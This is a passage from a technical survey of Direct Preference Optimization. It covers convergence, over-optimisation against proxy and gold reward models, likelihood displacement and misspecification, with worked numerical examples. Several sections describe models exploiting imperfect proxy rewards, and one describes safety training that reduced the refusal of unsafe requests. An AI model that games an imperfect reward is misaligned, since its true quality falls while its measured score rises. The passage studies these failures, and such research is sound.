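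The number of preference pairs that on-policy DPO needs provably grows with the logarithm of the desired precision. For any learner with a fixed dataset, the number grows with the square of the precision in the worst case. Ignoring constants, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the number of pairs needed for on-policy DPO and multiplies it by 100 for a fixed dataset.

The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, accurate labels and a simple model in which log-probabilities depend linearly on known features. Each round must also have enough preference pairs, and the required number can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting model and the ideal one. A starting model that almost never writes a good response takes many pairs to improve, with either kind of data.

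Fresh responses can also be better. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the push on a single response is proportional to how often it appears in the data, and to the gap between its actual chance of winning a comparison and the chance calculated from the model's implicit rewards. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the best answer, A, wins 76% of its comparisons with the reference model's answers, while DPO's implicit rewards initially give it a 50% chance. But A makes up only a fifth of the samples, so the first push in its favour is weaker than the push against C, which makes up half.

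One remedy is best-of-K sampling, which draws several responses and puts the one with the highest reward into the preference pair. Kim, Bai and colleagues analyse it in a model whose answers are single numbers scattered around a prediction. When the prediction is far from the truth, best-of-K sampling makes the loss more sharply curved, which generally helps optimisation. Their approximation gives about five times the ordinary curvature when the prediction is three standard deviations off. Near the truth, the curvature falls below its ordinary level, so the method helps mainly early in training. Their result for the size of the gradient is only an upper limit, so it allows for larger updates but doesn't show that they occur.

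In the same simple model, when DPO is repeated with each round using the previous round's model as its reference, the error falls roughly as one over the number of rounds, which is slower than linear convergence. All these analyses are of DPO, but the predicted rate depends on their simplifying assumptions.

The experiment with a real model measured final quality instead of speed. Kim, Bai and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and replaced the preferred responses in UltraFeedback with the best of the model's own samples, as scored by a reward model. The model trained on this new data won 52.7% of comparisons with one trained on the original pairs. A second round with new samples raised this to 58.6%, though that model had also received more training.

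### What a practitioner can take from "converges quickly"

In DPO, fast convergence can mean that the win rate levels off early. This is plausible, since in the two-response case nearly all the gain in quality comes while the loss is still high. It cannot mean that the model has reached a point where further training would leave it unchanged, because DPO has no such point when the labels are consistent.

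A flat margin curve at the end of a run doesn't prove that the model has converged. Xu and colleagues, like many others, steadily reduce the learning rate during training, which slows every curve whether or not the model has converged. The theoretical rates can't be converted into a number of updates, because they count exact steps or whole rounds of sampling in models far simpler than a neural network.

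Waiting for the margin to settle is therefore as poor a stopping rule as watching the loss. The alternative is to save checkpoints from early in the run and have a judge compare their responses. The checkpoints need to be close together because quality peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data in some of the later experiments by Rafailov and colleagues (2024).

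## How quality rises and then falls as the model moves from its starting point

Finding the point at which preference training goes too far requires measuring quality many times during a run, and human raters are too expensive for that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores were treated as the true quality of a response. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

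The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. Larger proxies and more preference data gave higher gold scores and a weaker decline.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline by itself. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both quality and noise are normally distributed, responses with higher proxy scores are still better on average, though by less than the difference in scores. When quality and noise vary equally, each extra point of proxy score brings an average of half a point of real quality, so quality keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better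 and keep rewarding length where it no longer helps.

### Why DPO seemed less exposed

In RLHF, the reward model scores every new response that the language model writes, however unfamiliar, so training can reinforce responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. DPO instead fits a classifier to a fixed set of pairs and never scores new responses, so the more obvious danger was ordinary overfitting, which usually starts after several passes through the data.

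*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) still describes DPO's over-optimisation as overfitting to the training set, a different problem from over-optimising a reward model. But quality often starts to decline during the first pass through the data, when every new batch consists of pairs the model has not trained on and the training loss is therefore close to a held-out loss. Overfitting may add to the damage in longer runs, but it is a poor explanation for a decline that starts this early.

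### The experiments on Reddit summaries

The evidence for an early decline comes from Rafailov and colleagues (2024), who tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, after SFT on the same dataset. They tried seven values of β for each method and model size, for a total of 63 combinations. Each run made one pass through the data, with four evenly spaced checkpoints. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written summaries from the dataset.

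With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. This pattern appeared both in the final models trained with different values of β and in checkpoints saved during training. A model can therefore pass the peak if β is too small or training goes on too long.

In the loosely constrained runs, the win rate peaked after about 25% of the data and then declined while the KL divergence kept growing. With 128 pairs per batch, a full pass took about 720 updates, so the peak came at around update 180, though the checkpoints were too far apart to locate it exactly. The learning rate rose for the first 150 updates and reached its maximum shortly before the win rate peaked. Evaluating only the final model would have missed the better model from earlier in training.

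Any one of these dips could be due to chance, as could the slight decline in the 2023 dialogue experiment. The later evidence is much stronger because the same rise and fall appeared with three loss functions and many values of β.

### Model size and loss function

The 1B model did worst. At the same β it moved much further from the reference model than the larger models did, its win rate stayed low, and it showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The 6.9B model was the least prone to over-optimisation.

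This differs from what Gao and colleagues found in RLHF. They compared only two sizes of language model, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The size of the reward model mattered much more. The two findings are compatible because a DPO model also serves as its own implicit reward model. Enlarging it enlarges both, and the benefit may come from the better reward model. Neither study tests this explanation.

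DPO and SLiC behaved similarly. IPO stayed closer to the reference model at the same β and was less prone to over-optimisation, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. These results fit IPO's fixed target for the margin. They are weaker evidence that IPO produces better summaries, because a method can avoid a decline by moving less far from the reference model.

### The fitted curve

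Gao and colleagues looked for a formula that would describe the rise and fall. They measured distance as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$, because for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data and log is the natural logarithm. A larger $a$ means a greater benefit from moving away from the reference model, and a larger $b$ means that the benefit fades sooner. In their runs, $a$ was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while $b$ shrank as the reward model grew.

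The peak lies where the slope is zero:

$$R'(d) = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the same curve to their results, using GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold score. The curve fitted well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so there is no strong reason to think the logarithmic formula is the true law for DPO.

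An invented example shows the effect of this choice. Let $a = 0.12$ and $b = 0.05$, and let $R$ be the gain in win rate over the starting model, so $R = 0.20$ is a gain of 20 percentage points. The last column gives the quadratic that starts at zero and has the same peak.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gain, logarithmic curve | Gain, quadratic in $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
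| 2 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 4.1 (peak) | 16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 122 | 0.00 | −0.40 |

The two curves are close up to the peak but diverge after it. The whole gain is gone at 2.7 times the peak distance on the logarithmic curve, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, and at twice the peak distance on the quadratic. If both fit the measurements about equally well, we can't tell from those measurements how bad a heavily over-trained model will be.

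Both curves suggest that stopping too early is safer than stopping too late. If training stops at half the peak distance, and so at a quarter of the KL divergence at the peak, the model keeps 85% of the maximum gain on the logarithmic curve and 75% on the quadratic. At twice the peak distance, it keeps 61% on the logarithmic curve and none on the quadratic.

Such a fit can't reliably predict the peak from a few early checkpoints, because the peak is sensitive to small changes in $b$. If $b$ were 0.04 instead of 0.05, the peak would move from a distance of 4.1 to 7.4, and the KL divergence there from 16 to 55. The logarithmic curve is also wrong near the start, where its slope is infinite, as Gao and colleagues point out. The quadratic form, which they use for best-of-n sampling, passed a harder test. They chose it from data with n up to 1,000, and it still fit data with n up to 60,000.

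### Distance and the role of β

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that direct alignment algorithms are still prone to over-optimisation but let developers work with fixed KL distances, which makes the trade-off easier to manage. This holds for the ideal solution, where β and the reward determine the KL divergence exactly, but much less for a model in training. In the summary experiments, smaller values of β led to larger KL divergences, but at a given β the divergence also depended on model size and kept growing throughout the run.

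One reason is that the DPO loss has no KL term computed on the model's own responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) shows that the loss restrains the model roughly as a KL penalty would, but only while the model is close to the reference model. The loss restrains the model through the responses in the preference pairs, which become less typical of what the model writes as it moves away from the reference.

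β is therefore a rough control, and developers who want to know how far a model has moved must measure the KL divergence on its own responses. According to the textbook, researchers watch this number closely in RLHF, partly because a very large value can reveal a bug.

A KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.9 for the best-of-128 baseline in the 2023 experiments. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, and that its score also peaked at a much larger divergence. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting quality, so Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare how hard different methods have optimised. The comparison between DPO and IPO calls for some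 caution for the same reason.

In their RLHF runs, an explicit KL penalty also did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Why training metrics do not show the peak

In the summary experiments, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was a useful guide to the win rate, so they don't show when to stop training. Rafailov and colleagues contrast this with pretraining and SFT, where a lower loss usually goes with a better model.

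In RLHF, the reward model is separate from the model that writes the responses, and the validation loss measures how good the reward model is. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, even when they differ in size and training data. DPO uses one network for both jobs, but its loss tests only how well the network judges fixed pairs of responses.

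Barla and colleagues also argue that validation loss is an unreliable guide to when to stop training, because it only loosely tracks the quality of the responses a model can write. A developer who uses held-out data only to compute this loss therefore still can't reliably tell when to stop.

A third measure, the change in the probability of preferred responses, has given conflicting results. In the summary experiments, the win rate rose at first as held-out preferred responses became less probable, then fell as their probability dropped further.

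*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) treats it as a warning if the preferred responses become less probable than under the reference model. It tested 16 DPO configurations, varying β, the learning rate and the number of steps, on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses software tools to handle customer requests. One configuration improved results on airline, retail and banking tasks. Another reduced the banking score to 0.01, and a third made the model lose much of its ability on airline and retail tasks. Such damage could occur even when the margin between preferred and rejected responses was wide. The probability of the preferred responses, compared with the reference model, was a better guide to choosing a checkpoint than the margin or the accuracy.

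The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. A post has many good summaries, so a model can move probability from one to another without harm. A request to change a flight may have only one correct tool call, so a model that makes that call less often will fail more often. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. For now, the probability of preferred responses is useful as a warning but cannot replace evaluating what the model writes.

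### How the amount of data changes the limit

More preference data should make it safe to move the model further from its starting point, but Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for how much further. In their experiments, training a reward model four times on the same data instead of once did not change the gold score, but training it once on four times as much data improved the score substantially.

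Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a rule. Suppose that the qualities of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most $K$. They prove that the average gain in quality cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit holds because a model that stays close to its starting point cannot concentrate on the very best responses. The second holds because $M$ comparisons carry information about at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the average by only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$.

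The useful KL divergence therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Collecting ten times as many raises it by only 2.3 nats. If every response is relevant to every prompt, increasing the data from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the greatest possible gain by about 10%.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy. The square root of the logarithm of the amount of data fitted these peaks well, explaining 95% to 99% of the variation across model sizes, optimisation methods, and clean and noisy labels. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, and in some settings the tests did not show which was better. Growth in proportion to the data, or to its square root, fitted much worse.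 These results are good evidence that returns diminish steeply, but they are less conclusive about the exact formula.

One of the two methods used by Aouad and colleagues reweights sampled responses by the exponential of the proxy score, which is the same formula as the ideal solution behind DPO. But they did not train a language model on the result, and they list policy training and human preferences among the things still to test. The rule is therefore only a plausible guide to how the peak moves under DPO.

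### Other models, tasks and judges

The summary experiments used small models from one family, one main task and one judge. In a supplementary test, Rafailov and colleagues also used Google's Gemma 2 2B and the Anthropic dialogue data from the 2023 paper. DPO and SLiC again over-optimised as the KL divergence grew. This makes over-optimisation a plausible cause of the slight decline in the 2023 curve, though that decline may have been only noise.

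Nguyen and colleagues review earlier experiments that compared methods that sample fresh responses with methods that use a fixed dataset. Both over-optimised, but the methods that sample fresh responses lost less quality. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data convincingly explained the difference.

Results for one larger model are less clear. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) introduced ε-DPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts β separately for each pair. They used it to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and evaluated checkpoints every fifth of a pass. KL divergence and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose together, which shows that a model can move steadily away from its reference model for most of a pass and keep improving on a chat benchmark. Because the runs used ε-DPO, they do not show that ordinary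 DPO would have avoided a decline.

Lee and colleagues also plotted quality against KL divergence on the Anthropic dialogue data. They trained Gemma 2 2B with four values of β from 0.01 to 0.5 and used a separate model, PairRM, to compare its responses with the preferred ones in the test data. The best result from ε-DPO was better than DPO's best. Two versions of TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training, moved further from the starting point and could not match ε-DPO at the same divergence. Quality can therefore differ between methods at the same distance from the starting point, so the curve for ordinary DPO is not a fixed limit on what preference data can achieve. With only four values of β per method, the comparison is better for ranking the methods than for locating a peak.

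These results don't support a general rule that quality peaks after a quarter of a pass through the data. The loosely constrained Pythia models peaked that early, but the Llama model trained with ε-DPO had not clearly peaked within one pass. Differences in method, β, learning rate, data and starting model could all contribute. A model that takes larger steps moves the same distance from its starting point after fewer examples, so distance is probably a better guide to when quality peaks than the share of the data used.

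The Pythia experiments give the most detailed record of how quality rises and falls under ordinary DPO, but they stop at 6.9 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues note that they lacked the computing power to test larger models. The decline seems to weaken with size in the Pythia models, but three sizes are too few to predict whether it disappears in much larger ones. The published curves of quality against KL divergence rely on automated judges, so it is still unknown when human readers would start to prefer an earlier checkpoint. These studies provide no comparable curve for skills with fixed correct answers, such as mathematics.

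## Why the loss lets probability leave the preferred responses

During DPO training, the preferred responses in the data often become less probable, although every update pushes their log-probability up. The loss allows this because it falls whenever the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's rises, even if both probabilities fall, as the earlier four-response example showed.

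Training can multiply the preferred response's probability only until it reaches 100%, but it can keep dividing the rejected response's probability without limit. A preferred response that starts at 20%, for example, can become at most five times as probable. Any probability the two responses lose in total must go to responses outside the pair, and the loss function has no term for those.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

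### Many models with the same loss

Rafailov and colleagues give a small example of this freedom in their 2024 paper. A prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains two contradictory pairs. The first response beats the second in one pair and loses to it in the other. The third response appears in neither. If the reference model gives the first two responses equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest for any model that does the same. A model with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) reaches that minimum, and so does one with (0, 0, 1), which always gives the third response, whether it is excellent or gibberish.

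Contradictory labels simplify the example by giving the loss a minimum, but the same freedom exists without them. Each pair constrains only the difference between two log-ratios, which stays the same when both fall by the same amount. Preference datasets often contain around 100,000 pairs, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token responses to a single prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that when the pairs leave this freedom and every prompt has some response outside the data, infinitely many models minimise the loss while giving probability to responses that no rater compared.

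The proof shows that the loss permits probability to leave the preferred responses, but not that training moves it. In the three-response example, the reference model already minimises the loss. The gradients from the two labels cancel there, so exact gradient descent would never move the model towards the third response, and any such shift must have another cause.

### A tree with 27 paths

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether training moves probability outside the data by using a small recurrent network that makes three choices in a row, with three options each time. The 27 possible sequences stand in for a language model's responses. They first trained the network with SFT on three sequences, then on a single preference pair made from two of those three, using DPO, IPO or SLiC with β at 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5.

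All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were in neither the SFT data nor the preference pair. That probability concentrated on a few of these unseen sequences instead of spreading evenly. The preferred sequence often lost probability too. Changing β had little effect on this pattern.

The DPO results were noisy. In one run the model kept much of its probability on the preferred sequence, and three repeats with the same settings gave different outcomes. We would expect this variation from a loss with many equally good solutions. But the experiment exaggerates the shortage of data by design, so it can't show how much probability a language model would lose when trained on thousands of pairs.

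### How preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

Razin and colleagues found the same effect in language models with an equally simple set-up. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in one token. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt and one pair of tokens, and repeated this for ten randomly chosen prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

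| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes and its variants, a variant of No |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah, variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of Yes |
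| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, variants of Sure |

The size of the drop in a preferred response's probability does not show whether the drop does harm. In one case, Llama-3-8B lost almost all its probability for "Yes", but that probability moved to tokens with the same meaning, such as lowercase "yes". The harmful shifts occurred when the two tokens in the pair had similar meanings. IPO produced similar results, and so did models that had not gone through SFT. Displacement does not require long responses, large datasets or an SFT stage, which earlier papers had blamed for it.

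Preferred responses can lose probability because of how a model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding. A token's score is the inner product of the two. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which raises the score of every token whose vector points that way.

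An invented example with two coordinates shows how this can favour the opposite answer. Let the first coordinate measure how affirmative a word is and the second how emphatic it is, so that "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−2, 1). "No" minus "Never" is then (1, −1), which is more affirmative and less emphatic. Moving by this difference adds 1 to the score of "Yes", subtracts 1 from the score of "No" and subtracts 3 from the score of "Never".

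| | Yes | No | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| After one step | 46% | 53% | 0.4% |
| After two steps | 87% | 13% | 0.01% |

The model has learned the intended preference, since the odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 17:1 to more than 900:1, but it did so by becoming more affirmative in general.

### Longer responses and rare tokens

A response of many tokens can lose probability in another way. Pushing a rejected response down lowers the probability of each of its tokens in the context where it occurs. The model turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax function, whose gradient raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable of them gets the largest increase.

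The next table shows one unit step of this kind for four tokens, assuming that each token's score can change separately.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| After pushing down D | 68% | 25% | 6% | 0.2% |
| After pushing down A | 44% | 44% | 11% | 1% |

A gains eight percentage points, but D had only one to lose, so almost all of the gain comes from B and C, which were not rejected. Pushing down a common token has a milder effect because all the other tokens gain.

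This side effect occurs at positions that appear only in the rejected response. Where the two responses first diverge, the loss also pushes the preferred token up, which cancels the side effect. But a network makes similar predictions in similar contexts, so a change made in the rejected response's contexts can carry over to the preferred response. If the preferred response uses tokens like B, it loses probability to whichever tokens were already most likely.

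In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) observed a related pattern in a small network with four prompts and ten responses, two of which appeared in no pair. The preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it while the two unseen responses gained. The effect was mild when the network started with a high probability for both the preferred and the rejected responses, as it would with on-policy data. In that case, the probability of the best response peaked at about 60%, and the unseen responses gained little. This fits the softmax calculation, in which pushing down a rare token distorts the distribution more than pushing down a common one.

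Yan and colleagues also argue that the lost probability spreads randomly among unseen responses. The other experiments make this unlikely. In the tree, the probability concentrated on a few sequences, and in the one-token tests it moved to words that the geometry of the vectors favours.

### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

The most worrying result comes from Razin and colleagues, who tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal always counted as better than a non-refusal. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them.

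After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Refusal was the only goal of this training, so it did not involve the usual tradeoff between safety and helpfulness.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, similar to the pair "No" and "Never". Training on two refusals teaches the model to favour one over the other, but both can lose probability, and that probability can go to an answer that complies.

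To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the model's hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred response to get a vector $H_w$, and do the same for the rejected response to get $H_l$. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The score is high when the rejected response's vector extends far in the direction of the preferred one. Its formula comes from an analysis that treats the hidden embeddings as free parameters and replaces a set of coefficients, most of them positive in practice, with 1. Computing the score takes one pass over the data and no training.

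The score predicted displacement well despite these simplifications. Razin and colleagues divided UltraFeedback by CHES score and trained Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B separately on groups of 512 pairs. Without exception, the higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost, while preferred responses in the lowest-scoring groups gained probability. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the two responses and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict the outcome.

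For the refusal data, the team used a length-corrected version of the score, because the original tends to be high when the rejected response is longer. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Training on those pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it, and raised it more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusals fell again with larger shares.

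The filter discards 85% to 95% of the dataset, which is a serious drawback, and the team tested it only on refusals. The low-scoring pairs also tended to contain one refusal and one harmful answer. A developer could select such pairs using only the judge's labels, so part of the benefit may not require the score. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two harmful answers, which supports this simpler explanation.

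### When a fall is expected

Rafailov and colleagues point out that some fall in the preferred responses' probability is unavoidable when SFT has fitted the reference model to them, as in the 2023 dialogue experiment. If SFT has reproduced the distribution of preferred responses, averaging over the preferred responses is the same as averaging over the reference model's own samples, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] \approx -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

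Since a KL divergence is never negative, any change to the model, good or bad, makes the preferred responses less probable on average.

The earlier example with answers A, B and C shows such a fall alongside a clear improvement. If the reference model copies the preferred responses perfectly, the DPO optimum with β at 1 changes the probabilities of the three answers from 0.30, 0.34 and 0.35 to 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. The average reward rises, but the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls by 0.31 because A, the best answer, gains probability at the expense of B and C, which make up most of the preferred responses.

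This argument explains why a fall in the probability of the preferred responses need not cause alarm, but we can't use it to tell whether a particular fall is harmless, because the KL divergence on the right grows whether the probability goes to better or worse responses. The one-token experiments started with SFT on the preferred tokens, as the argument requires, and "Yes" still replaced "No".

The harm from displacement depends on what else the model might write. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is usually benign there. The risk is greater when only a narrow range of answers is acceptable, as with the tool calls discussed earlier. This is also true of prompts the model should refuse, and the danger arises when both responses in the pair are refusals.

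### Why the ranking of a pair rarely changes

DPO, like IPO in the earlier example, can lower its loss without making the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models it tested scored below 60% on common datasets.

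For DPO, the paper derives the exact loss at which a pair's ranking changes. Let $c$ be the log of the ratio between the reference model's probabilities of the rejected and the preferred response. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only if its loss on that pair is at most

$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

When β is 0.1, the loss is about 0.31 at $c = 10$, less than half its starting value of 0.69. It falls to 0.007 at $c = 50$ and 0.00005 at $c = 100$. Such values of $c$ are common for full responses, because small differences in the probabilities of hundreds of tokens add up. In the paper's plots, $c$ is often in the hundreds.

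The pair's weight in the gradient also shrinks before the model reaches that point. With $c$ at 100 and β at 0.1, the weight has fallen to about 0.00005 by the time the two responses are equally probable.

The paper's results from training GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic dialogue data match this calculation. At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the decrease in loss came from wider margins on pairs that were already in the right order.

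The objective itself is not the main obstacle, since its ideal solution would widen the margin much further than training does in practice. With accurate preference rates, that solution reaches the limit given earlier for a pair with mixed labels. If 75% of raters prefer the better response and β is 0.1, it multiplies the reference model's odds of the better response over the other by about 59,000. For four public chat models, the paper estimated that ideal training would usually produce a ranking accuracy of 93% to 99%, depending on the model, but their actual accuracy was 40% to 42%.

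A model with low ranking accuracy can still write well, and the paper doesn't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. A longer response, however good, usually has a lower probability because it contains more tokens. With a correction for length, the same four models scored 53% or 54%. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in DPO training, but later the win rate declined while ranking accuracy kept rising.

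### Reversed preferences with unlimited data

DPO can go wrong even with unlimited preference data and perfect training, the case that Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. A statistical method is misspecified when none of the solutions it can choose from matches the process that generated the data. For DPO, this happens when the network cannot represent the true reward. Training then picks the implicit reward that best fits the recorded comparisons.

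The example has three responses with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a model with one adjustable parameter, $\theta$. The probabilities of the best, middle and worst responses are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. At the start $\theta$ is 0, so all three are equally likely. The model cannot raise the probability of the middle response without lowering that of the best one.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the middle and the worst response. Raters prefer the middle one 73% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. DPO fits this by raising $\theta$, and the best response loses probability even though no rater has judged it unfavourably. If most comparisons are between the best and the middle response, DPO lowers $\theta$. The table gives the solution for each extreme with $\beta = 1$.

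| | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Mostly middle against worst | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.85 |
| Mostly best against middle | 51% | 19% | 31% | 2.20 |

The labels are accurate in both cases, so whether training helps depends only on the mix of comparisons. This reversal is worse than ordinary displacement because a worse response becomes more probable than a better one. RLHF with an accurate reward model would avoid the mistake, because all three responses would be scored and lowering $\theta$ would raise the average reward.

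A model with one parameter is an extreme case, and a network with billions of parameters can fit far more preferences. But there are still more possible responses than parameters, so misspecification remains possible. The example doesn't show how often misspecification causes a reversal in practice.

### Whether DPO and RLHF still agree

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, locate the problem in the derivation of DPO. They argue that DPO and RLHF pursue the same goal only if the ideal RLHF model gives every preferred response a higher probability than its rejected counterpart. This requires

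$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\,\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The right side measures how large a deficit in the reference model the reward can overcome. The earlier reference model makes the rejected response 100 times as probable as the preferred one, and a reward advantage of 1 overcomes this deficit only if β is below about 0.22. If β is 0.1, the ideal RLHF model makes the preferred response about 220 times as probable as the rejected one.

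According to Yang and colleagues, when the condition fails, DPO optimises a relative advantage over the reference model instead of absolute agreement with human preferences. This describes the danger fairly and fits the low ranking accuracy of real models.

Yang and colleagues' claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent "if and only if" the condition holds is too strong if equivalent means having the same optimum. The step that replaces the reward with a ratio of probabilities is valid whichever response the ideal model favours. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* derives a single formula for the ideal odds under both methods, which also covers cases where the optimum ranks a pair wrongly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also favour the rejected response in such cases. The condition therefore determines when the shared optimum agrees with the labels.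 Whether DPO and RLHF reach the same model depends more on other assumptions, such as accurate preference rates and a network that can represent the optimum.

### How much poor coverage explains

Most of these failures involve responses that the preference pairs leave out. The third response in the contradictory example, the unseen paths in the tree and the word "Yes" in a comparison of "No" and "Never" all gain probability, though no rater has judged them. Poor data coverage is therefore a plausible common explanation. If the pairs included every response that the model might write, the loss would penalize the model for giving probability to the bad ones.

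Poor coverage alone can't make preferred responses less probable, however. If each response could be adjusted separately, as Pan and colleagues assume in their proof, a DPO step on one pair could only make the preferred response more probable, no matter how few responses the data cover. It loses probability when responses share parameters, because making one response less probable also makes similar ones less probable. Gaps in the data leave the resulting drift uncorrected.

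Better coverage is not always enough either. In the one-parameter example, the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, which Gopalan and colleagues stress satisfies a standard coverage condition. DPO still reverses the preference if some pairs appear in the dataset much more often than others.

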